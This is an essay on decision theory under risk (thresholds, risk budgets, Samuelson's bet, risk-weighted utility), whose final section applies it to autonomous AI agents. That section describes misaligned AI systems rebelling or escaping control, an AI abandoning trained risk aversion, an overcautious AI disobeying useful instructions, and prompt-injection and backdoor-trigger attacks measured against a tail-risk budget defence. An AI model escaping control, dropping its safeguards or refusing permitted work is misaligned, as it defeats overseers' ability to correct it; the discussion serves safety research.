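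This works for the skiers because the risks fall on different people, but Lee-Stronach's patient with three conditions faces all the risks herself. If each treatment has a 4 per cent chance of harming her, all three together have an 11.5 per cent chance, and the doctor may give any one of them but not the whole course. Here too, whether the limit permits all three treatments depends on whether they count as one action or three.

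Counting risks person by person also creates a new problem, which Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, illustrates with a soldier in a just war. The soldier may not impose more than a 10 per cent risk of wrongful death on anyone. He can end the war in any of three ways, and each would save many times more lives than it cost:

- He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
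- He can bomb a building with 500 people in it. There is a 10 per cent chance that they are all innocent, and otherwise they are all combatants.
- He can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, which will kill a million innocent people.

The threshold forbids the soldier from shooting the brother but permits destroying a city, because every inhabitant of the ten cities faces exactly a 10 per cent risk. If outcomes are worse when more innocent people die, the nuclear attack is statewise dominated, because it certainly kills a million of them and the shooting kills at most one. A defender of individual rights could deny that we should rank outcomes by the number of victims, since the brother would prefer the missile. But that is a lot to deny just to avoid a conflict between two skiers.

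### Huemer's problem for lexical priority

Huemer argues that the problem extends to any view with lexical priority, on which one consideration outweighs any amount of another. Such views needn't include prohibitions. Derek Parfit, for example, suggested that losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, would be a change for the worse no matter what lesser benefits came with it.

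Huemer tests thresholds against a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases in which one act changes what the other does. A bomb technician, for instance, can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but cutting both sets it off. The clauses don't exclude the skiers, because shooting one doesn't affect the other's avalanche or whether he is innocent.

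When the overriding consideration is a reason to do something, the error is reversed. Suppose a donor has $20,000 and believes that a new masterpiece is worth more than any amount of help for the poor, as long as the chance of getting one is above 10 per cent. Two artists each need $10,000, and each has an 8 per cent chance of producing a masterpiece. If the donor considers each gift separately, neither chance is high enough, so the money should go to the poor. But the two gifts together have a 15.4 per cent chance of producing a masterpiece, so the donor should support both artists.

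Huemer prefers to give up lexical priority. If the certain breach of a duty has a large but finite weight W, a chance p of breaching it has weight pW, so a series of acts has no cutoff to cross. However, enough of a lesser good can then justify even a certain breach, which believers in absolute prohibitions deny.

### A ceiling instead of a cutoff

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, try to keep the priority without a cutoff. They consider the view that saving a life is better than preventing any number of mild headaches. One could model this view by giving a life infinite value, but then no risk to a life, however small, could be worth taking for the sake of lesser things. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, in *Absolutism and its Limits*, call that implication untenable. Lazar and Lee-Stronach instead cap the total value of preventing headaches and maximise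 expected utility.

In an example from Lee-Stronach's thesis, saving a life is worth 10 units, and the value of curing headaches approaches 10 but never reaches it. A donor with $1,000 can cure 10,000 headaches, worth about 5 units, or support a charity that will almost certainly fail but has a 1 per cent chance of saving a life. That chance is worth 0.1 units, so the donor should cure the headaches. If the charity were certain to save a life, no number of cured headaches would outweigh it.

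The lower the ceiling, the more absolute the priority of saving lives over headaches. With a ceiling of 10, enough headaches can outweigh any chance of saving a life short of certainty, but with a ceiling of 6, no number of headaches can outweigh a chance above 60 per cent. The model still contains a kind of threshold, but it comes from the values of the outcomes, so the donor doesn't have to check each act against it.

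The model does not yet specify what happens when the donor receives another $1,000. Suppose each further $1,000 spent on headaches adds half as much value as the one before. If the donor counts the headaches already cured, the first six donations are worth 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on down to about 0.16. A seventh would add 0.08, so the donor switches to the charity that might save a life. If the count restarts with every donation, each one is worth 5 and the donor never switches.

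Lee-Stronach rejects restarting the count each time because it makes a gift's value depend on how the donor divides it. On the same assumptions, $1,000 given at once is worth 5 units, but ten instalments of $100, each valued separately, are worth 6.7 units for the same headaches. Thirty instalments are worth about 20 units, twice the value of a life, so the total no longer has a ceiling. He is also dissatisfied with always counting past acts, and looks for a principled account of when to count them.

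Always counting them, however, ensures that the donor avoids dominated sequences, because the donor then maximises the expected utility of the total. Starting the count again is narrow bracketing. Orthodox expected utility theory can represent an absolutist's priorities, but the absolutist is sure to avoid dominated sequences only by evaluating the acts together in one calculation.

### One budget for all the risk

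A designer who wants to keep a limit can give the agent a single risk budget for all its actions. If the budget allows a 5 per cent chance of at least one disaster, the agent can take five independent actions that each carry a 1 per cent risk, because their combined risk is 4.9 per cent. A sixth would exceed the budget. The agent can't get around the limit by dividing an action into smaller ones, because the risk of every part counts towards the total.

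The budget has to cover some period, though, and the haulage firm can exploit the boundary between periods. With a budget of 1 per cent a year, it still can't send the single load. But it can send one small load on 31 December and the other on 1 January, which is the same dominated plan as before. Giving each driver a separate budget has the same effect if the firm sends two drivers. The risk also builds up over time. A firm that uses its whole budget every year for 50 years has about a 39 per cent chance of causing at least one explosion.

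A risk budget that never resets closes this gap, but Huemer argues that it would forbid almost any criminal justice system in a large society. Suppose courts may run at most a 5 per cent total risk of punishing an innocent person, and convict only when the chance of innocence is one in 20,000. Although this standard is far stricter than any real court's, the courts would exceed the budget at the 1,026th conviction.

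If each juror has a separate budget instead, the standard of proof depends on who is on the jury. A juror who has never convicted anyone could accept a 5 per cent chance that the defendant is innocent, but one who has already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent could accept only about 1 per cent. Huemer takes this as evidence that we shouldn't judge an act by the other risks the agent has run.

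A total limit can also forbid the option that is best for everyone involved. In another of Lee-Stronach's cases, a doctor has thirty patients, each with a 90 per cent chance of responding well to drug A and a 10 per cent chance of responding well to drug B. The wrong drug harms the patient. Giving everyone drug A has about a 96 per cent chance of harming somebody, so even a limit of 95 per cent rules it out. Yet drug A is the better choice for each patient, and any other assignment makes harm to somebody even more likely.

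### Does a risk survived still count as spent?

Suppose an agent with a 5 per cent limit on its total risk of disaster has taken four actions at 1 per cent each and knows that none of them caused a disaster. If those risks still count towards the limit, it has about 1.1 per cent left, enough for one more such action. This keeps the total risk, as judged from the start, within 5 per cent. But the agent has to turn down opportunities that a new agent in the same position could accept, because of disasters that can no longer happen.

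If survived risks don't count, the agent gets its full 5 per cent budget back after each action it survives. Over 100 actions with a 1 per cent risk each, the chance of at least one disaster, judged from the start, is again 63 per cent. This budget is stricter than a limit on each action only when the agent takes several risks before learning how any of them turned out.

So an agent that wants the budget to limit its total risk has to count the risks it has already survived and plan how to use the budget. Suppose the haulage firm has a budget of 1 per cent for the year. In January it can make a trip that earns 1, with a 0.9 per cent chance of an explosion. In June it can make a trip with the same risk that earns 5. The January trip has a positive expected profit, so a firm that takes every profitable trip its budget allows accepts it and then has to refuse the June trip. By waiting, it could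 have earned 4 more at the same risk. It knew about both trips in advance, so it has followed an equiprobably dominated plan while staying within its budget.

### When the budget runs out

The simplest rule for an agent that has used up its risk budget is to take no further risks. The agent often can't follow this rule, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. For example, a doctor who stops treating patients leaves them to their illnesses, and a lorry parked with explosives on board can still explode.

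Lee-Stronach proves that this difficulty affects any rule that forbids some risky acts regardless of the alternatives. In his example, a doctor may never give drug C, which might cure the patient but is too dangerous. In some situation, the only alternative will be drug D, which is certain to kill her. Drug C is then better for the patient in some states and worse in none, yet the rule still forbids it. If the rule also forbids drug D, it gives the doctor no reason to choose the drug that might save her. To avoid this, the rule has to take the alternatives into account, for instance by requiring the least risky option when none is within the limit.

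An agent that always takes the least risky option once its risk budget has run out can still act, but its attitude to risk changes abruptly. The haulage firm accepts a 0.9 per cent chance of an explosion to earn 1 while its budget is intact, but refuses a one-in-a-million chance of an explosion to earn 5 once the budget has run out. It would do better to take fewer poor trips early on and save some of its budget for good ones, which amounts to requiring the same minimum earnings per unit of risk throughout the year.

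If the firm knows every trip it will be offered, it can work out the price that keeps the total within its budget. Otherwise, it has to guess and will either leave some of the budget unused or run out early. It could instead drop the budget and keep only the price, as in Huemer's proposal to weight a breach of duty by its probability. At a price of 100 per explosion, the firm would send the single load, however anyone counted the trips. But like the penalty on the traveller's delays, a price doesn't cap the total. If worthwhile trips keep coming, the firm will keep accepting them, and the chance that it eventually causes an explosion will approach 1.

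## Does long repetition make risk aversion unreasonable?

Repetition can make either a gain or a disaster almost certain. When it makes a gain almost certain, an agent that keeps refusing favourable bets will very probably end up poorer than if it had accepted them. This objection differs from dominance, because in a few cases refusing still leaves the agent better off.

### Samuelson's bet

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering some colleagues at lunch a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. One of them refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take a hundred such bets.

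A single bet gains $50 on average, with a standard deviation of $150. A hundred independent bets gain $5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of only $1,500, because the spread grows with the square root of the number of bets. The colleague would lose money only if he won 33 tosses or fewer, and the chance of that is about 0.04 per cent.

Refusing all hundred bets is still not dominated. An agent that accepted every bet would be $100 down with 33 wins and $10,000 down with none. An agent that accepted only some of the bets could still lose money, because it could lose every bet it accepted. Refusing them all is the only plan that guarantees no loss, so no other plan dominates it, even stochastically.

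Samuelson shows that always choosing whichever option will more probably leave you better off, a rule that would justify taking a near-certain gain, can produce a cycle. Suppose X has a 51 per cent chance of a small gain and otherwise brings a large loss, Y changes nothing, and Z has a 51 per cent chance of a small loss and otherwise brings a large gain. If you follow the rule, you prefer X to Y and Y to Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z turns out better than X about 74 per cent of the time, so you also prefer Z to X.

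Requiring a higher probability doesn't solve this. Suppose someone will draw one of 100 tickets numbered 0 to 99, and there are 100 contracts, also numbered 0 to 99. A contract pays its own number plus the ticket's number in dollars, less $100 if the sum is 100 or more. Swapping any contract for the next one, with 0 following 99, gains $1 on 99 of the tickets and loses $99 on the other. An agent that makes every trade with a 99 per cent chance of leaving it better off will swap 100 times and return to its original contract. If each swap costs a cent, it ends up $1 poorer whichever ticket is drawn.

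### Samuelson's theorem

Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximiser must refuse a series of bets if it would refuse a single such bet at every level of wealth it could reach during the series. For the hundred bets, those levels run from $9,900 below its present wealth to $19,800 above.

The proof works backwards from the last bet. Whatever the outcome of the first 99 bets, the agent would rather not take another, so adding the 100th lowers its expected utility in every case and therefore on average. The agent therefore prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, it prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to preferring no bets to one.

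A CARA agent illustrates the theorem well because its attitude to the bet never changes with its wealth. With α = 0.005, one bet has a certainty equivalent of

−(1/0.005) ln[½ exp(−1) + ½ exp(0.5)] ≈ −$1.65.

For this agent, the certainty equivalent of a set of independent bets is the sum of their individual certainty equivalents, so a hundred bets are worth −$165. It would pay up to $165 to avoid them, even though together they have a 99.96 per cent chance of making money. If α were below about 0.0048, it would accept both the single bet and the hundred.

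Exponential utility penalises large losses heavily. In the calculation for the hundred bets, about half the weight falls on results with 18 wins or fewer. The agent loses at least $4,600 in these cases, and their combined chance is about 3 in 100 billion. The agent's refusal therefore depends on cases so rare that nobody could check their probabilities from experience.

The theorem's condition is also demanding, and few people value money in the way it requires. Thoma (2019) works out the implications in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*. To refuse the bet, an agent must value the next $200 no more than the last $100. If it refuses at every level of wealth, the value of an extra dollar must at least halve with each further $200, so once the agent is $2,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth at most 0.2 per cent of what it was.

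### Refusing one bet and accepting many

If the condition fails, an expected utility maximiser can make the same choices as Samuelson's colleague. Suppose an agent counts each dollar below its present wealth as 2.25 units and each dollar above it as 1 unit. *Ambiguity aversion in the long run* (Liu and Colman, 2009) takes this ratio from Tversky and Kahneman's work on loss aversion. One bet is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 225 = −12.5 units, so the agent refuses it. (Liu and Colman print −25.) Two bets together are worth 37.5 units, so the agent accepts the pair. The theorem doesn't apply because the agent would accept a single bet if it were $200 ahead. But if its reference point moved to its new wealth after every result, it would refuse each bet when they were offered one at a time.

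Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argues that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and quite common. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, finds the opposite pattern in a standard family of utility functions. With utility −1/w, where w is wealth, an agent accepts one bet if it has at least $401 but needs $1,103 to accept eleven. An agent with $1,000 would therefore take one bet and refuse eleven. These results are compatible because they concern different utility functions. Whelan's agent can gain only a limited amount of utility from getting richer, but its utility falls without limit as its wealth approaches zero, and losing all eleven bets would cost it $1,100.

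In experiments, people often behave like the colleague. In a study by Redelmeier and Tversky, reviewed by Liu and Colman, most participants accepted repeated bets but refused the corresponding single one. Liu and Colman's own experiment, with hypothetical prizes, found a similar effect for unknown odds. With one draw, 22 of 69 students chose an urn that had an unknown mixture of balls but offered a larger prize, and with a hundred draws, 35 did.

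### Thoma's argument against risk-weighted utility

REU seems well suited to the colleague's choices. If r(p) = p² and every dollar is worth the same, the REU of a prospect equals the average of the worse of two independent tries at it, since the chance that both tries reach some level is the square of the chance that one does. In two tries at Samuelson's bet, the worse result is a loss three times out of four, so one bet is worth −$25. Two bets are worth −$12.50, three are worth $9.38 and a hundred are worth about $4,155. (Thoma gives $4,004.56, which is slightly too low.)

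Thoma argues that this apparent success undermines the theory. We decide every day how to get to work and what to eat, and many of these choices carry small risks. Suppose taking the train is a gamble with the same utilities as Samuelson's bet, and cycling is safe. An REU agent will cycle both times if it plans two journeys together, but will take the train every time if it plans three.

The risk function applies to total utility, so even risks involving different goods affect each other. If a risky restaurant offers the same gamble, an agent that plans two journeys and two lunches together will accept all four risks. A bet worth −$25 on its own is worth about $46 when added to 99 others, close to its average of $50.

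Thoma then relies on the common view that we may simplify a decision by considering it in isolation only if we would choose the same way after considering everything relevant. For a resolute agent, the other risks it will take in its life are relevant. So a resolute REU agent should treat small risks almost as an expected utility maximiser would, and the theory no longer supports the everyday caution that made it attractive.

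A defender could let the agent decide how many choices to consider together. Thoma replies that the same risk function would then permit the agent to accept all, some or none of the bets, depending on how it grouped them. The theory would give it little guidance, and the risk function would no longer describe a steady attitude to risk.

The argument is weaker against a sophisticated agent. Suppose the agent knows that it will be offered a hundred bets and will learn each result before the next offer. It reasons backwards from the last bet, which it would value at −$25 by then, and refuses them all. It gives up an almost certain gain, but as Thoma points out, forgoing the bets is not a sure loss. However, as in Hammond's tree, the agent would pay to bind itself. It would pay up to $4,155 to be held to all hundred bets, and that plan is statewise dominated by taking all the bets without paying.

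The timing of the results changes what this agent chooses, though Thoma holds that it makes no difference. If the agent sees each result before the next offer, it refuses all hundred bets. If the results all come at the end, each new bet joins the unresolved ones, and any bet after the first raises the value of the whole set. The later selves would keep accepting, so the first self accepts too, and the agent takes all hundred bets.

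### How long is the long run?

Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, agrees that repetition often brings risk-averse theories closer to risk neutrality but denies that it makes them redundant. We can see why by asking how many repetitions are needed. For our REU agent, n independent copies of a gamble with average μ and standard deviation σ are worth about

nμ − σ√(n/π).

If the gamble pays d more on average than a safe alternative and has standard deviation σ, the agent prefers n copies of the gamble once n exceeds roughly σ²/(πd²). For Samuelson's bet, σ is 150 and d is 50, so three copies are enough.

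Wilkinson's main example needs far more repetitions. A donor can spend $50 on curing one person of blindness, or on lobbying that has a 1 per cent chance of curing 101 people. Lobbying cures 1.01 people on average, only 0.01 more than the sure option, with a standard deviation of about 10. The donor would have to face this choice some 320,000 times before our REU agent preferred to lobby every time. (Wilkinson puts the number at 11, but direct calculation doesn't support this.) Wilkinson finds that an expected utility maximiser whose utility is the square root of the number cured would need more than 2,540 repetitions. Few donors give that often. If the two options had the same average, a risk-averse agent would never switch to lobbying.

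Wilkinson also tries to prove that expected utility maximisers whose risk aversion strictly rises or falls with wealth eventually rank repeated options by their averages. This claim is too broad. An agent with utility −exp(−0.005w) − exp(−0.01w) becomes less risk-averse as it gets richer, but it refuses Samuelson's bet at every level of wealth. By Samuelson's theorem, it also refuses every package of such bets.

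Rare decisions with high stakes are a more important exception. Most people choose a career only a few times, and Wilkinson mentions Harry Truman's decision about whether to use nuclear weapons. Suppose our REU agent has already accepted a hundred of Samuelson's bets and someone offers it one more at a thousand times the stakes, with an even chance of winning $200,000 or losing $100,000. Even a hundred wins on the small bets would bring in $20,000, so accepting the large bet would give the agent a 50 per cent chance of an overall loss. The agent refuses, even though the large bet gains $50,000 on average, because accepting would lower the value of its position from about $4,155 to about −$20,400.

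Thoma's conclusion is about small stakes, so she and Wilkinson can agree on what the agent does here. They disagree about whether a theory is a real alternative to its rival if the two differ mainly in rare, important choices. Wilkinson's view that it is one is more convincing, especially for moral decisions, where those choices may matter more than all the others together.

Wilkinson has another reply that works less well. If we think everyday caution is reasonable, we can attribute a more extreme risk function to the agent, so that it stays cautious even after counting all its other choices. For some choices the function need only be slightly more extreme, but for Samuelson's bet it must be far more extreme. With r(p) = pᵏ, an agent would refuse the package of a hundred bets only if k were above a thousand. Such an agent would not stake $1 on a 99 per cent chance of winning $20,000.

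### The premise behind the charge of irrationality

Samuelson's theorem shows that, under its condition, an expected utility maximiser can't refuse one bet and accept a hundred. It doesn't show which choice is the mistake. Samuelson thought his colleague was wrong to want the hundred. The economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler thought the hundred bets were obviously worth taking, so they considered it a mistake to refuse one. The psychologist Lola Lopes thought both choices were sensible and blamed expected utility theory.

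According to Stefánsson's *Is risk aversion irrational?*, the argument counts against people who don't accept that theory only if we assume event-wise dominance as well as transitivity. Suppose we divide the possibilities into events, exactly one of which will happen. Event-wise dominance requires an agent to prefer X to Y if it would prefer X given each of the events. In Samuelson's case, the events are the possible results of the first 99 tosses. Given any of them, the agent would refuse the last bet, so the principle requires it to prefer 99 bets to 100.

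This is much stronger than statewise dominance, though it looks similar. The first 99 tosses don't determine the last one, and whenever the agent wins the last toss, the package of 100 bets pays more than the package of 99. Statewise dominance therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer the package of 99. An REU agent can refuse the last bet given any result of the others and still want it as part of the package of 100.

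Event-wise dominance is very close to the independence condition that theories like REU were designed to reject. Stefánsson concludes that the argument begs the question against anyone who thinks this kind of risk aversion can be rational. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the principle is false. Gustafsson uses other premises in his coin tree argument for independence, which a defender of REU still has to answer. Samuelson's bet is a vivid example of the disagreement, but it doesn't add support for the principle.

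### Endless repetition

If the agent keeps refusing forever, the near-certain loss might seem to become certain. *A Conceptual Foundation for the Theory of Risk Aversion* (Aumann 2016) uses this idea to define risk aversion without measuring anything in money. At each step, an agent can choose a lottery or its certainty equivalent, and it always takes the certainty equivalent. Its policy is risk-averse if, with probability 1, it eventually becomes and stays worse off, by its own ranking of sure outcomes, than if it had taken the lotteries.

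The definition applies to endless sequences of independent lotteries whose stakes don't grow without limit or shrink to nothing. If the stakes shrank quickly, the first few lotteries could permanently decide who was ahead, and if they kept growing, a late loss could always wipe out the earlier gains. Within expected utility theory, Aumann shows that a policy meets the definition if the agent's absolute risk aversion, measured on a scale derived from its preferences between sure outcomes, stays above some fixed positive level. Our CARA agent is a simple case.

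Aumann offers this as an account of what risk aversion is, not as a proof that it is irrational. It also doesn't settle what an agent should do in a finite series, because there is no number of bets after which the accepting agent is certain to be ahead. After 1,000 of Samuelson's bets, the chance that it is behind is below one in 10²⁵ but not zero, and the largest possible loss has grown to $100,000. For the CARA agent with α = 0.005, the growing loss matters more than its shrinking probability. This agent values 1,000 bets at −$1,653, ten times as bad as 100 bets, and the value keeps falling as the series gets longer. So refusing can be almost surely inferior in an endless series and still be the better choice for this agent in every finite one.

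### Correlation and ruin

The calculations so far assume that the bets are independent. Stefánsson suggests that someone who would buy a warranty for one laptop might not buy warranties for a hundred, because the money saved on warranties would almost certainly exceed the repair bills. He assumes that thorough quality control makes the breakdowns independent. If all the laptops had batteries from the same faulty batch, buying more of them would offer much less protection against repair bills larger than the savings.

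Even a weak correlation between bets can stop the chance of an overall loss from falling towards zero. Suppose every pair of Samuelson's bets has a correlation of 0.1. However many bets the agent takes, the standard deviation of the average result per bet stays above $47 (150 × √0.1), nearly as much as the average gain of $50. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, the chance of an overall loss levels off at around 15 per cent.

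The agent must also be able to keep playing. Samuelson's colleague would have been held to all hundred bets, but an agent with little money may have to stop after a few losses. Suppose it has $300, accepts one bet at a time and stops if it runs out. Let q be the chance that it ever falls $100 below its present wealth. Half the time this happens at once. Otherwise it is $200 up and has to fall by $100 three times, so

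q = ½ + ½q³,

which gives q ≈ 0.618. To lose $300, the agent has to fall by $100 three times, so its chance of going broke is 0.618³, or about 24 per cent, even though every bet is in its favour. With $1,000 the chance is about 0.8 per cent.

Samuelson points out that an insurance company adds to its possible losses when it insures more ships, but each of its owners bears less risk when more owners share the same ships. He thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets at a hundredth of the size, each staking $1 to win $2. The CARA agent that valued the original hundred at −$165 would value these at about $49, close to their expected value of $50. If the agent with $300 staked $10 each time to win $20, its chance of ever going broke would fall from 24 per cent to less than one in a million.

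## What do these results imply for rules governing autonomous AI agents?

An autonomous AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as reading files, running code and making payments, often without a person approving each one. Developers can make it cautious by training it to have a risk-averse preference, or by adding a check that blocks overly risky actions without changing its preferences. Researchers proposed both kinds of rule in 2026. The preference they recommend passes the dominance test, although current training produces it only roughly. The checks work on any agent, but they apply a risk limit again at every step and can lead the agent into dominated plans.

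### Paying an AI system not to rebel

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill consider a misaligned AI system, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend. Such a system might try to escape human control even if it would probably fail, because it has little to lose. They suggest giving it something to lose by paying it for its work and letting it spend the money as it likes, subject to some vetting. But if the system is risk-neutral and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of seizing all the universe's resources, its developers would have to offer it more than half of those resources to dissuade it.

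Thornley and MacAskill therefore propose training AI systems towards CARA in resources such as money and computing power. In their main example, α is 0.01 per dollar, so an AI with w dollars has utility 1 − exp(−0.01w). A failed rebellion leaves it with nothing, and a successful one can't give it more than 1 unit of utility, however much it seizes. With a 50 per cent chance of success, rebelling is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that the developers will keep their promise to pay it x dollars, cooperating is worth

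0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)).

This exceeds 0.5 when x is more than 100 ln 51, or about $393.18. The AI therefore prefers a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of any sum, however large. If it discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth as much to it as $394 now.

How much the developers must offer depends heavily on how much the AI trusts them to pay. If it were 90 per cent sure of being paid, $82 would be enough. If it thought that a rebellion was more likely to succeed than the developers were to pay, no sum would be enough. Forethought accepts that the scheme would fail with extremely powerful systems, and intends it for earlier ones that would have a real chance of failing if they rebelled.

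The value of α matters less. An AI with an α ten thousand times smaller would need about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be cheap for a very capable worker. If α is too high, the AI would prefer small, safe thefts. With an α above about 0.072, it would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394.

### Why train towards CARA?

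An AI with exact CARA preferences maximises expected utility, so it never chooses a dominated plan if it applies its utility function to its total resources. An AI that followed a rank-dependent rule such as REU would violate independence and could end up paying to restrict its own later choices. Forethought treats this as a safety problem as well as a waste of money, because a sophisticated AI might notice that its preferences made it pay for things it could have had free, and decide to stop being risk-averse. An AI with CARA preferences would not have this reason to abandon its risk aversion.

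A CARA agent that refuses a bet also refuses every independent series of such bets, so long-run arguments give it no reason to accept. Many copies of an REU agent, however, might agree to gamble together even though each would refuse alone.

A CARA agent is also easier to train. Our REU agent refuses one of Samuelson's bets but accepts it when it already holds 99 others, so a trainer who sees it accept can't tell whether that was a mistake without knowing what else the agent expects to receive. A CARA agent makes the same choice whatever independent risks it faces elsewhere. Forethought says that no other kind of risk aversion has this feature, which is true within expected utility theory. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues describe averages of CARA certainty equivalents that also have it, but these violate the independence axiom, so CARA is still the only option that both has this feature and satisfies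 the axiom.

Discounting can break this consistency. Forethought defines an AI's wealth as what it owns plus the present discounted value of its future payments. If the AI recalculated that value every year and kept α at 0.01, it could plan to take a gamble and then refuse it when the time came, like the agent with exponential utility that discounted next year's costs.

Valuing all payments in the dollars of one fixed date removes the reversal. But the AI then becomes less risk-averse about sums in current dollars, and after ten years the $394 offer would have to rise to about $1,020. That is still a small sum, so a developer who uses CARA can afford to fix the date.

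### Would such an agent be useful?

Critics object that an AI with these preferences would be a poor worker. An AI that runs a company or a research programme has to take some risks, and an agent that prefers $394 to a slightly smaller chance of the universe seems unlikely to take them.

Forethought replies that the AI would be cautious about its own resources, not its employer's. Hedge funds already pay cautious traders in ways that encourage them to take risks with the fund's money. Suppose an AI must choose between a project that earns its employer $400,000 for certain and one with an even chance of earning $1 million or nothing. If it gets a commission of 0.01 per cent, it compares a sure $40 with an even chance of $100, and picks the safe project. This costs the employer $100,000 on average. But if the project earns Y dollars, the employer can pay

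−100 ln(1 − Y/2,000,000).

The AI's utility from the bonus is then Y/2,000,000, which is proportional to the employer's earnings. The safe project pays the AI $22.31 and the risky one pays $69.31 or nothing, and the AI now picks the risky one. The formula works because the employer knows the AI's utility function and can cancel out its curvature.

The employer also has to be able to measure Y. AI safety research is hard to evaluate, and critics point out that payment can only buy work as good as the employer can recognise. Forethought suggests audits, criticism by other AI systems, and paying later, when people can judge the work better. Paying later helps if someone will eventually be able to tell good work from bad and the AI believes this. If the AI is 51 per cent sure of being paid in five years, the necessary offer rises from $394 to about $633.

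CARA can also make an AI so averse to large losses that it refuses useful instructions. Forethought imagines an AI that wants to create blue paperclips and prevent red ones, and has the same utility function for paperclips as for dollars. It would turn down a near-certain chance of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. No gain can give it more than 1 unit of utility, but 2,000 red paperclips would give it about −485 million. It would accept the gamble if the possible loss were 1,800 red paperclips.

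An AI that cared about human welfare in this way might disobey any instruction that slightly increased the chance of a disaster. Paying the AI reduces the problem, because it could use the money to make a disaster a little less bad. If it is 90 per cent sure that it could do this, it will tolerate about a tenfold increase in the risk. Forethought concedes that payment doesn't fully solve the problem, and advises developers not to combine CARA with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare. A preference that passes the dominance test can still be unsafe, because an AI can consistently make a trade-off that its developers would hate.

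### Does trained caution carry over?

Developers can safely train an AI only on small gambles, but they need it to be cautious about enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, 2026) tested whether caution learned on small gambles carries over to large ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on low-stakes gambles and then offered it hypothetical prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, it chose the safe "cooperate" option about 2 per cent of the time. The rate rose to about 70 per cent when they trained the model on worked examples, 52 per cent with pairs of better and worse answers, and 39 per cent when they adjusted its internal activity directly.

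These are large effects, and Zhang and colleagues found similar ones in four other models. But they conclude that the models' caution isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. If a model chose safely 70 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, it would have less than a 3 per cent chance of choosing safely ten times in a row.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried a different method. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character, including the CARA formula with α = 0.01, and trained four models to behave as they would if they were always given that description. The researchers trained the models on open-ended questions and reserved menus of options with numerical probabilities for testing.

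Dhoot and colleagues also changed the form of the test, for example by hiding the decision inside a longer task or having the model act through a software tool. On four such tests of caution, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose the CARA option 90 and 95 per cent of the time on average, while versions trained directly on the menus chose it 46 to 57 per cent of the time. For the two Gemma models, however, training on the menus worked at least as well. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question close to the point where a CARA agent would be indifferent. All four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which could make promises of later payment less effective.

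An AI can again end up with dominated plans if its risk aversion varies between contexts. Suppose it follows CARA with α = 0.01 when choosing from a menu but is risk-neutral when acting through a tool. It would then be like the firm with a cautious trader and a bold one. Faced with the traders' two decisions, it would choose the same dominated pair of options and end up $7 worse off at the same odds.

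Forethought accepts that real AI systems can only approximate CARA, but argues that this won't push them to abandon it, because changing their preferences wouldn't remove their computational limits. That seems right for calculation errors, but not for differences between menus and tools, which come from training and which the AI might well notice.

### A shared budget for tail risk

A check on actions doesn't depend on the agent's goals. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian et al., 2026) proposes one for agents built on language models. These agents can be attacked at many points, for example through instructions hidden in a web page they read. Many existing defences check each step separately, but this one sets a single risk budget for the whole task.

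Before each step, the system samples several possible results and gives each a risk score. The score combines fixed checks, such as whether the step involves passwords or an outside address, with an automated judgement of the step in context. The system then averages the worst scores, giving the most weight to the very worst, and compares this average with the remaining budget.

- If the average is below the remaining budget, the agent takes the step.
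- If the two are equal, the agent takes the step and then stops.
- If the average is higher, the system rejects the step, returns to the point before it and asks the agent for a different action. After a set number of failed retries, such as three, it gives a safe standard reply and ends the task.

After each step, the system subtracts the actual result's score from the budget. Pan and colleagues recommend a budget of about 20 and an average over roughly the worst 5 per cent of results. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over four language models.

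| Attack | No defence | Best rival defence | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 76.9% | 63.9% | 45.2% |
| Malicious instructions in material the agent reads | 48.6% | 46.0% | 29.7% |
| Hidden trigger planted in advance | 85.2% | 63.6% | 35.2% |

When nobody was attacking, the agents completed about as many tasks with the budget as without it (63.6 against 61.8 per cent). The budget therefore seems to interfere very little with ordinary work, but many attacks still succeed. Pan and colleagues also tried removing parts of the system. With GPT-5.2, the first kind of attack succeeded 48 per cent of the time against the full system, 78 per cent when the system used the overall average instead of the worst cases, and 81 per cent without the budget. Attacks succeeded only 70 per cent of the time with no defence, so we can't attribute the difference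 between 48 and 81 per cent to the budget alone.

Estimating rare risks from samples is also difficult. If a disastrous result has a 1 per cent chance and the system draws 20 samples, it will miss that result 82 per cent of the time.

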